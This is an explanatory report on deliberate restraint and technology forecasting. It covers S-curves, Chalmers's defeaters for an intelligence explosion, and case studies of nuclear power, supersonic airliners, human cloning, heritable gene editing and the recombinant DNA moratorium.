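# Deliberate restraint and the pace of technology: whether human choice can limit progress, and what that does to growth forecasts

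## What a growth forecast assumes about human choice

Deliberate restraint is a decision not to develop, release or use a technology, or to do so more slowly, even though it is feasible and someone would gain from it. A company may hold back a product that works, or a government may forbid research that its own scientists want to pursue. Such decisions are a problem for trend extrapolation, which fits a rule to past growth and extends it into the future. The rule usually has no term for the possibility that the people doing the work will choose to slow down, and arguments about the forecast tend to be about whether physical limits or a shortage of money or ideas will stop growth first.

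### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, then stays constant however large the quantity gets. A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every T years reaches y₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years reaches 200 after two years, 400 after four and 102,400 after twenty, since ten doublings multiply the start by 1,024. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth of 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply a quantity by a thousand, while doubling every two years takes twenty.

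Growth often slows as it approaches some limit, and the curve then takes the shape of a stretched S. The best-known S-curve, the logistic curve, follows the equation

y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y is the quantity, y′ the speed at which it grows, k its early growth rate and L the limit. While y is small beside L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The table sets the exponential example beside a logistic curve with the same start, the same k and a limit of 10,000.

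| Year | Exponential | Logistic, limit 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 388 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,391 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 3,926 |
| 16 | 25,600 | 7,211 |
| 20 | 102,400 | 9,118 |

The two differ by 3 per cent at year 4, which ordinary measurement error could hide, but at year 20 one is eleven times the other.

Fitting an S-curve to early figures rarely gives a reliable estimate of the limit. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data carry plenty of information about k but very little about the bracket, which the paper calls the damping term. It constructs a family of curves in which damping has no effect until the quantity reaches half its limit. Up to that point, curves with very different limits are identical, so even unlimited perfect measurements could not distinguish them. The paper also finds that, in practice, S-curve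 forecasts typically place the slowdown close to the present and leave the final level highly uncertain. A forecaster who distrusts the exponential therefore gains little by fitting an S-curve instead.

One of their illustrations uses the standard account of how a technology spreads, which sorts users into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early adoption figures come entirely from the first two groups. If the later groups behave differently, those figures can't be used to predict where the curve will flatten. The same reasoning applies to people who may never adopt the technology but can forbid it. Legislators and voters often pay little attention to a technology while it is small, and in those cases a forecaster can learn almost nothing from its early growth about what they will allow.

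### Three reasons a curve bends

A technology's growth depends on people who put in effort, find the money and have permission to carry on. Anyone who extends the growth curve assumes that effort, money and permission will continue to whatever extent the trend requires. The amounts of effort and money may have to rise steeply. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer-chip capacity, held despite an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry used vastly more labour and capital. The doubling looked automatic on a chart, but it continued because people approved larger budgets.

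A curve of this sort can bend because of a physical limit, because inputs run short, or because of a decision.

A physical limit applies whatever people choose, but forecasters can be sure that one exists without knowing when it will take effect. Oil is finite, for example, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues (2021) describe a steady stream of later forecasts that world production was about to peak, during which it kept increasing.

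The inputs to progress are researchers, money, experiments and, in artificial intelligence, compute, which is the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Inputs can run short, or each unit can yield less progress. In drug research, for example, Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A firm that closes a laboratory because returns have fallen has, in a sense, made a choice. But this falls outside the definition of deliberate restraint, because the firm is responding to cost and has given up nothing that it expected to gain from.

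People can choose to slow growth even when inputs are plentiful and no limit is near. World population is not a technology, but it provides an unusually well-documented example of a forecast that left out this possibility. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The curve was hyperbolic, which means it grew faster than an exponential. In a simple hyperbola, the quantity doubles each time the time left before a fixed date halves, and it reaches infinity on that date. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not believe this literally, according to Time (1960), and used the equation to make a point.

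The model projected more than 25 billion people by 2020. The United Nations' estimate for 2024 was about 8.2 billion, and the annual growth rate had peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Population still kept up with the projection until about 1993, so for thirty years after the growth rate peaked, a forecaster who checked only the population totals would have had little reason to doubt the model.

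Falling birth rates explain part of the departure. The global rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had argued that lower birth rates could prevent the crush they described. Most people were making decisions about their own families, not the world's population, and changes in their circumstances helped shape those choices. Nobody was giving up a technology, so this was not deliberate restraint as this report uses the term. It does show how a forecast can go wrong despite sound data and an excellent fit, because the equation treated as fixed something that people were free to change.

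### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Some forecasters write the condition into the forecast. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, did so for an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His version of the argument then runs:

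1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because, if it covered anything that would prevent an intelligence explosion, his conclusion would amount to little more than that the explosion will happen unless something prevents it. The definition rests on his principle that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He therefore sorts defeaters into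 two kinds, those where motivation is lacking and those where circumstances are unfavourable.

- **Situational defeaters** are unfavourable circumstances. His examples include a nuclear war that sets technology back and a shortage of resources.
- **Motivational defeaters** are a lack of motivation, or a motivation to the contrary. He places both disinclination and active prevention here.

Disinclination means that people do not want to take the step. Chalmers thinks it possible that most humans will feel this way as the event draws closer. Active prevention means stopping those who do want to take it, by legal, financial or military means, though he says this might not work indefinitely. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because they were designed to or because they conclude that successors would be against their interests. Any of this could happen on the way to AI,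 between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

Active prevention counts as a matter of motivation only for society as a whole, some of whose members have overruled others. A researcher whose project the law has shut down is as motivated as before, but the researcher's circumstances have changed. Disinclination has to be nearly universal to work, since a single willing and able developer undoes it, whereas active prevention can work against determined opponents for as long as somebody enforces it.

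Chalmers distinguishes defeaters, which prevent an existing capacity for an intelligence explosion from being realized, from structural obstacles, which would mean that the capacity never existed. Structural obstacles might include an upper limit on intelligence close to the human level, or diminishing returns, where each gain in intelligence produces a smaller gain in the next generation of machines. Thorstad's objection is structural. He argues that defenders of the explosion argument have not justified the rapid, sustained growth it needs, and this objection would stand even if everyone wanted the explosion and nobody interfered. A decision to hold back, by contrast, is a motivational defeater in Chalmers's scheme. Chalmers admits that the line between defeaters and structural obstacles is blurry, and gives resource limits as his example.

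Chalmers predicts superintelligence only "absent defeaters", so a reader may accept everything he claims about machines and still have no ground for concluding that it will arrive. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. In his view, nothing internal to artificial intelligence can rule them out, and their likelihood must be argued "on other grounds". He puts his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half but gives no number for the defeaters. He reports a discussion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, who agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because prevention would only raise the chances of a foreign power getting there first. This is an informal opinion about one government, which is too little to support a probability estimate.

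Prinz (2012) commented that, on Chalmers's argument, the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and suggested that humanity might destroy itself by disease, environmental damage or weapons before any singularity. Chalmers answered "perhaps so, perhaps not" in *The Singularity: A Reply*, and said he was content with the limited conclusion that a singularity will come absent defeaters. That is reasonable for his purpose, which was to make sceptics say which premise they reject. But his conclusion is a conditional forecast, which holds only if a stated assumption is true. A forecaster needs an unconditional forecast, which gives weight to every possibility, including restraint. If an outcome has a 90 per cent chance absent defeaters, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a defeater that would block it for the whole period, its unconditional chance is 45 per cent.

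His long time frame also makes it easy to overlook how long a halt might last. A ten-year halt hardly affects a prediction that allows centuries, but it could make a five-year prediction badly wrong. AI forecasts now often cover only a few years, which may be why the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, states that it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### The forms of deliberate restraint

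Chalmers's motivational defeaters are broader than deliberate restraint in that they include lack of interest. Restraint means that someone decides against a technology even though it is feasible and someone stands to gain from it. Cases of restraint differ in the stage at which the decision applies, who makes it, and how it affects the pace of technology.

Restraint on research leaves the underlying knowledge undiscovered. Restraint on development means the knowledge exists but nobody builds the system, or nobody builds it at the largest feasible scale. Restraint on release means a developer has built the system but withholds it. Restraint on use applies to a technology people can already obtain, as when a hospital declines to let software make diagnoses.

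How restraint affects an AI forecast depends on the stage at which it occurs and on what the forecast measures. The frontier means the most capable systems in existence at a given time, released or not. Withholding a finished system therefore doesn't lower the frontier, although a plot of only released systems will show progress stalling. Restraint on use doesn't affect the frontier at first either, but it may slow progress later if lower sales leave developers with less money for compute.

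For a similar reason, the effect of restraint depends on who exercises it. The leading developer sets the frontier, so if it stops alone, the frontier stands still only until a rival catches up. If a developer in third place stops, the frontier may not be affected at all. An agreement or a law can hold the frontier in place, provided that it covers everyone capable of advancing it.

A pause stops development temporarily. Pacing keeps development slower than the fastest feasible speed without stopping it. A ceiling is a level of capability that developers may not exceed, though they may approach it at any speed. The effects of each can be compared using the time horizon, a common measure of AI capability. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds about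 half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Suppose the most capable system has that horizon, and that without restraint the horizon doubles every six months, reaching eight hours after a year. During a one-year pause, it would stay at two hours. Pacing that stretched the doubling time to a year would bring it to four hours by the year's end. Under a six-hour ceiling, it would grow at full speed for about nine and a half months and then stop. On a chart, the curve under a ceiling would rise steeply and then go flat, much as it would at a physical limit, and a reader could not tell from the measurements alone that somebody had chosen the level.

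## Telling deliberate restraint apart from physical limits, cost and weak demand

A chart rarely shows why a curve flattened. To explain it, we need to know what people could have built, what they stood to gain and why they stopped. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, collects case histories in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to learn when other concerns outweigh large incentives to pursue a technology. It counts a case as a "resisted technological temptation" if some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concern about harms that would not fall directly on that actor.

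Deliberate restraint is broader than AI Impacts' criterion because it does not depend on motive. A government that bans a foreign machine to protect a domestic industry is exercising restraint, but the ban would not meet that criterion.

AI Impacts has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (large-scale intervention to cool the planet) and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more cases that the group considers plausible but has not yet investigated, including the genetic engineering of humans. Because the group looked specifically for restraint, its collection can show how restraint works but not how often people hold back from a tempting technology.

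### Four questions to ask about a missed forecast

The criterion leads to four questions about any technology that fell short of expectations:

1. Was the technology feasible at the time?
2. Would it have paid, and who would have received the money?
3. Who stopped it, and what reason did they give?
4. Did progress continue where the rule did not apply?

If a technology was feasible, a physical limit did not stop it. It is harder to tell whether it would have been profitable, because a delay can do society great harm even when no company stood to gain by avoiding it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives the example of covid vaccines. Faster trials could have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. He considers this uncertainty about who could profit the biggest reason to doubt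 that his group's cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Stated reasons need checking, since a company with a failing product may prefer to blame a regulator. Comparing places with different rules helps, because it shows what happened to the same technology without the restriction. But countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment.

Technologies also go undeveloped when nobody opposes them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year at the time. An investigator therefore has to find the decision that caused a delay before calling it deliberate restraint.

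### Nuclear power: the forecasts for 2000

In 1975 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published an article forecasting the world's nuclear capacity at the end of the century. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gave 3,600 gigawatts as the most likely figure and 5,300 as a maximum. One gigawatt is roughly the capacity of a large reactor. At the end of 2000, the IAEA counted 438 plants with a total capacity of 351 gigawatts.

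| World nuclear capacity in 2000 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission, minimum | 2,450 |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, maximum | 3,950 |
| IAEA article, most likely | 3,600 |
| IAEA article, maximum | 5,300 |
| Actual | 351 |

Critics of nuclear power often quote an IAEA forecast of 4,450 gigawatts, which they date to 1974. That number is the midpoint of 3,600 and 5,300, which may be its source, but the agency's own article does not present it as a forecast. Actual capacity was about a tenth of the most likely figure and a seventh of the lowest estimate in the table.

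Goodman and Krymm allowed for a considerable slowdown in their forecast. Capacity had more than quadrupled between 1970 and 1975, doubling about every 2.3 years, and their most likely case had it doubling about every 4.7 years from then on. Capacity actually grew slightly less than fourfold in twenty-five years.

They also saw that people might hold the technology back, and listed licensing, public attitudes and government commitment among several constraints that forecasters could not yet quantify. The maximum case assumed that all constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years and that cost alone would decide what utilities built. It was therefore a conditional forecast, much like Chalmers's claim about superintelligence "absent defeaters", but with a number. Removing the constraints raised the estimate by less than half, which suggests that the forecasters expected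 them to have little effect.

### How much of the nuclear shortfall was weak demand

Goodman and Krymm assumed in their fuel estimates that reactors would produce 70 per cent of their maximum possible output. At that rate, 3,600 gigawatts would generate about 22,000 terawatt-hours a year. In 2000, reactors generated 2,448 terawatt-hours, about 16 per cent of the world's electricity according to the IAEA, so the world total was about 15,300. The forecast reactors would have produced over 40 per cent more electricity than the whole world generated that year. Even if nobody had objected to nuclear power, there would have been too little demand for all that electricity.

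A rough calculation separates the effect of weaker demand from that of nuclear power's smaller market share. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear stations to supply more than half of the world's electricity. Supplying half of what the world actually generated in 2000 would have taken about 1,100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, if those reactors ran as well as the real ones did. The gap between the forecast of 3,600 gigawatts and 1,100, a factor of 3.3, therefore reflects weaker demand, plus a small contribution from reactors that ran better than expected. The gap between 1,100 and the actual 351, a factor of 3.1, reflects nuclear power's smaller share of the market.

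Other evidence is consistent with a demand effect of this size. Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues reported in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power* (1989) that electricity use in industrialized countries had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of the early 1970s, and by about 3 per cent a year since. Over twenty-five years, growth of 7 per cent a year multiplies electricity use by 5.4, and growth of 3 per cent by 2.1.

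Choice can explain at most nuclear power's loss of market share, and probably not all of that. A new kind of power station gains share mainly when utilities build new stations. If demand doubles every ten years, as it does at 7 per cent growth, utilities must build as much capacity in a decade as they already have. At 3 per cent they have more than twenty years to do it, and the old coal stations keep most of the market in the meantime. Slower demand would therefore have reduced nuclear power's share even if people had welcomed it.

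### What the country comparisons add

France is the closest example of what would have happened without strong opposition. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government announced a large reactor programme without public or parliamentary debate. The protests that followed achieved much less than those elsewhere, and in 2000 France got 76.4 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. If the whole world had matched that share, it would have needed about 1,700 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, still less than half the 1975 forecast.

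French planners also overestimated demand. According to Global Chance, a French association of energy experts, an official 1973 report projected consumption of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but actual consumption was 430. Other countries cancelled reactors as their forecasts fell, but EDF, the French state electricity company, cancelled none of its orders, and France ended up with more nuclear capacity than it could use well. Some of the cancellations elsewhere were therefore sensible responses to lower demand than expected, even though there were also protests against nuclear power at the time.

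AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares France with Italy, Germany and the United States. Italy is the clearest case of choice. It had built four nuclear plants by the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In a referendum the next year, 70 to 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on three technical questions, and by 1990 none of the plants was operating. A later government tried to return to nuclear power, but 94 per cent of voters rejected its plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The technology was feasible, and neighbouring France went on using it. Italy's loss is harder to establish, because the estimate of more than €50 billion comes from the government that wanted to reverse the decision, which had an obvious reason to choose a high figure.

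Germany restrained nuclear power gradually at first, then abruptly. No new reactor construction started there after 1982, as regulation made building more expensive, although German rules raised costs less than American ones did. After Fukushima, the government responded to public fear of an accident by deciding to close the reactors that were still running, and the last shut in April 2023. Construction costs cannot explain those closures, since the owners had already paid them. The reactors worked and were worth having. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth $0.2 billion a year.

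American nuclear power is the hardest case to judge because the United States never voted to abandon it. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes the increase to increasingly strict safety rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sometimes changed them during construction. Between 1978 and 2013, no company started building a reactor that it later finished.

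AI Impacts estimates that generating a fifth of US electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion a year in direct costs. It assumes that, under different rules, nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, a figure based partly on South Korea, where reactors cost about a quarter as much to build. It finds almost no direct saving compared with natural gas, so an American utility that could buy cheap gas may have had little financial reason to build reactors. Most of the remaining benefit would have been cleaner air and lower carbon emissions, which a utility cannot sell.

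There are also reasons not to attribute the whole rise in cost to American regulators. Korzekwa reports that costs in both France and the United States fell with experience until about 1970 and then began to rise, though much more gradually in France. Because the two countries had such different politics, the shared timing suggests a common cause. One possible cause, described by Semenov and colleagues, is that designers kept making reactors larger to save money per unit of output, but the larger plants had more components and were harder to operate and maintain. Another, mentioned by Goodman and Krymm, is that utilities needed to borrow heavily just as inflation and interest rates peaked.

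The timing gives some help in separating these causes. Forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the US would have in 1980 rose from 40 gigawatts in 1962 to 150 in 1970, then fell to 102 in 1974, even though oil had become far more expensive. The fall came five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often blame for the industry's decline. Local opposition was older, and had stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. Goodman and Krymm list regulation and public acceptance among the causes of delays to nuclear plants, along with construction problems, parts shortages and difficulty raising money, but they do not say how much each contributed.

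Later forecasts were still too high, but by much less. In 1987 the IAEA's low estimate of nuclear capacity in 2005 was 503 gigawatts, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend* gives 368 for the end of 2005. By 1987 forecasters knew that demand was growing slowly, so they could not blame the miss on another demand surprise of the same size. Chernobyl had happened the year before, and the Soviet Union, which had more reactors under construction than any other country, soon collapsed. World capacity was 377 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*, or 7 per cent more than in 2000.

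### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that airlines would buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only fourteen entered service with Western airlines, all Anglo-French Concordes. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, so supersonic airliners were clearly feasible. The dispute is over whether the aircraft could have made money if governments had let them fly freely.

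Two American decisions look like restraint. The first was in March 1971, when Congress stopped funding Boeing's prototype supersonic airliner, with a Senate vote of 51 to 46. Opponents objected to airport noise, possible damage to the upper atmosphere and sonic booms, the loud bangs heard on the ground when an aircraft passes faster than sound. But many of them also objected to the cost. The government was paying most of the development costs because private investors would not. After the vote, Boeing was free to continue with its own money but chose not to. Refusing a subsidy is a much weaker form of restraint than prohibiting a product, and a company that expected large profits would have had good reason to look for other backers.

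In 1973 the FAA went further and banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over US land. The ban fits AI Impacts' criterion well, since the sonic booms harmed people on the ground rather than the airlines or their passengers. It ruled out supersonic flights on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, where they would have saved several hours. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde that January, before the rule took effect. But the ban may still have influenced their decision, because the FAA had proposed it in 1970 and the airlines could expect it.

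Concorde had serious commercial problems even where it was allowed to fly at supersonic speed. It carried about 100 passengers, while the Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, could carry more than three times as many and burned far less fuel per passenger. Concorde also lacked the range to cross the Pacific without refuelling. Then the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. The Atlantic was one of the busiest and richest markets in the world and was open to supersonic flight throughout, yet only the national airlines of the two countries that built Concorde bought it.

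The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, faced no public campaign or ban on flying over land. It began carrying passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, in November 1977, but the service ended after 55 passenger flights, following the crash of an improved version on a test flight. Permission to fly over land was therefore not enough to sustain a supersonic passenger service. The Tu-144 was less reliable than Concorde, however, so its failure is weak evidence of what a better design could have done.

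Cost and weak demand therefore explain most of the shortfall in the 1970s. The ban may have mattered more later. It limited speed, not noise, so even a much quieter aircraft could not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. Investors had little reason to pay for research into quieter designs while the largest domestic market for air travel was closed to supersonic flight.

In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and to develop a standard based on noise. The order could not repeal the ban by itself, because the FAA still had to change its rules. No supersonic airliner was in service at the time, so repeal could not quickly revive supersonic travel. Over a longer period, though, repeal would provide better evidence than the 1970s can. If manufacturers still failed to find buyers once quiet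 supersonic flight over land was legal, the case that cost is the main obstacle would be much stronger.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people expected a human clone within a few years, and in 2001 two fertility doctors, Panayiotis Zavos and Severino Antinori, said they would produce one. No birth of a human clone has been verified. Dozens of countries prohibit reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it.

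Animal cloning, which the rule did not cover, continued to progress. Companies clone horses, cattle and pets for paying customers, and in 2018 Chinese scientists reported the birth of two cloned monkeys. But the method was still very inefficient. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the monkeys were the only healthy births from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. A human programme with similar results would have meant many failed pregnancies, and possibly children with severe illnesses. The main reason scientists give for refusing to try is this risk, to which the children could not consent.

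Weak demand also helps explain the absence of human cloning. Most infertile couples have other ways to have a child, and few people seem to want a genetic copy of themselves. Bans on cloning therefore affected very few potential customers, so the case offers little evidence about whether a ban would survive strong commercial pressure.

Heritable gene editing has more potential buyers. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. Grace calls the genetic manipulation of humans a notable example of a valuable technology that countries barely pursue, even though it would make them more competitive and they haven't explicitly coordinated to avoid it. She mentions this briefly in a list of guesses. The competitive advantage is speculative, because traits such as intelligence are influenced by thousands of genetic variants,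 each with a tiny effect, and nobody can yet edit them safely in an embryo. For many single-gene diseases, couples can already use embryo screening to have an unaffected child, so the remaining unmet need is real but fairly small.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the girls resistant to infection. His work showed that an edited embryo could lead to a live birth, though the edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people, and they may not have reached every cell. Scientists around the world condemned him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and from 2021 Chinese criminal law explicitly covered the implantation of edited or cloned embryos. A third edited child had been born by then,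 and no later birth is publicly known.

Heritable editing and ordinary gene therapy make an unusually close comparison because both can use the same editing tool, CRISPR. Doctors are allowed to edit a patient's body cells because the change will not pass to descendants. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia announced that they had treated a baby with an editing therapy designed for him alone. CRISPR treatment for patients went from laboratory discovery to approved medicine in little more than a decade, while work toward pregnancies with heritable edits nearly stopped.

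Part of that difference is technical. A doctor can remove a patient's blood cells, edit them and check them before returning them to the body, whereas an error in an embryo may affect every organ and later generations. Even so, choice played a larger part in this case than in the other three. The necessary skills and equipment are common in fertility clinics and biology laboratories, so a less cautious society would have made many more attempts by now.

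In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. The restraint came under new pressure later that year, when Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. No American law bans the practice outright, but since late 2015 Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Investors in the field are betting that such rules will change or that another country will allow the work.

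### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA technology joins genetic material from different organisms and copies it in a living cell, usually a bacterium. American biologists developed the basic methods in 1972 and 1973. The field had no official growth forecast, but its founders saw both its promise and its possible dangers. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer.

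The moratorium was real restraint, because the experiments were feasible, researchers wanted to do them, and the danger they feared would have fallen on the public as well as on themselves. Scientists around the world largely complied. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

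The rules seriously hindered one of several teams competing to make human insulin in bacteria and may have helped another to win, but they had little visible effect on when the product arrived. A Harvard team wanted to use natural human DNA, which the guidelines allowed only under the strictest containment, and in 1978 it had to travel to a British military laboratory to find a suitable room. Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals instead, which brought them under lighter rules, and they announced success that September. US regulators approved the resulting medicine in 1982, only eight years after Berg's letter.

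Local resistance faded in much the same way. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted the riskier experiments for several months. It then allowed them under local regulation, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

The moratorium was so brief partly because the people who had stopped the work wanted to restart it and had arranged a meeting to decide how. By contrast, legislators control most of the embryo-editing bans and gain little by lifting them. Korzekwa similarly argues that regulators in general take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, and that hardly anyone holds them responsible for the benefits that a refusal prevents.

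### When restraint takes the form of cost

Cost and deliberate choice can be parts of one process, though people who explain the nuclear and supersonic shortfalls by cost often present it as an alternative to choice. For example, a regulator may require a safety feature that makes a nuclear plant so expensive that the utility cancels its order. The utility is responding to cost, but the regulator, or the voters who wanted a stricter regulator, chose to accept that cost in return for safety.

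Restraint can keep a technology expensive, and this effect can grow over time. Many technologies follow an experience curve, also called Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. Korzekwa argues that opposition to nuclear power reduced the number of plants and discouraged small experiments with new designs, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make reactors cheaply and safely. If cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, a product costs about a third of its original price after five doublings, but still costs 64 per cent if a rule stops production after two. An economist who studies the technology decades later will find it too expensive to compete and may conclude that nobody needed to restrain it.

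High cost and weak demand can also make restraint easier. Congress gave up little in 1971 when it ended a supersonic programme that private investors did not want, and a ban on human cloning upsets very few people. Restraint is therefore probably most common where temptation is weakest, so a long list of abandoned technologies may make societies look better at resisting strong temptations than they are. Germany's decision to close working reactors is better evidence of such resistance than the vote in Congress, because Germany gave up more.

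It is sometimes impossible to tell whether a slowdown was intended. AI Impacts is unsure whether American nuclear rules became so expensive because activists meant to stop the industry, or because the regulator had no reason to care whether anyone built a plant. If safety policy slowed construction by accident, it was not deliberate restraint in the full sense, since nobody decided that the technology should advance more slowly. A forecaster may not need to resolve this, because progress slows either way. The distinction matters more for predicting what happens next, because a government can correct an accident more easily than it can overrule voters who wanted the slowdown.

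Even with good records, it may be impossible to assign each cause a fixed percentage of the shortfall. In the rough calculation for nuclear power, if nuclear had reached its forecast market share but demand had stayed weak, capacity in 2000 would have been about 1,100 gigawatts instead of 351. If demand had matched the forecast but nuclear's share had stayed small, capacity would have risen by a similar amount. Both changes together would have produced the full 3,600 gigawatts, because their effects multiply. About 1,700 of the missing 3,250 gigawatts required both changes, so an analyst can attribute them to either weak demand or the lost market share, depending on which is corrected first.

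## Whether restraint can hold when others want the technology

Few people stood to gain much from cloning a human or from reviving Boeing's supersonic airliner, so those decisions were fairly easy to keep. Restraint is harder when a technology would give its owner power over a rival. Many writers think nobody can hold such a technology back for long, because whoever stops simply hands the lead to someone who does not. The argument has four premises:

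1. Someone will always want a sufficiently useful technology.
2. Those who abstain lose to those who do not.
3. Rivals cannot abstain together, because neither can check that the other is keeping the agreement.
4. Knowledge spreads, so anyone who wants the technology will eventually be able to build it.

The conclusion is that restraint changes who gets the technology first, but not when it arrives. If so, a forecaster can extend a growth curve without considering human choice.

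Even if all four premises are true, the claim about timing does not follow, because a leader that stops alone still delays the technology until the next developer catches up. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how far ahead the leader is.

### Vinge, Bostrom and Dafoe on inevitability

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) made an influential argument that restraint would fail. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He accepted that this might prove impossible, for example if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. But "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, even if every government in the world were terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military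 or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge applies the same reasoning to weaker forms of restraint, arguing that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He offers no historical evidence for these claims, and the only ban he mentions comes from fiction.

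The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological efforts do not stop. The conjecture doesn't predict when this will happen, since "eventually" could mean ten years or ten thousand.

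The proviso that effort continues can also be read in two ways. If it refers to science as a whole, the conjecture implies that a ban in one field will eventually fail if research continues elsewhere. If it refers to effort in the field itself, the conjecture would not apply to a permanent worldwide ban. On either reading, the proviso makes the claim conditional, like Chalmers's "absent defeaters". It gives no reason to expect the effort to continue, which is the point in dispute.

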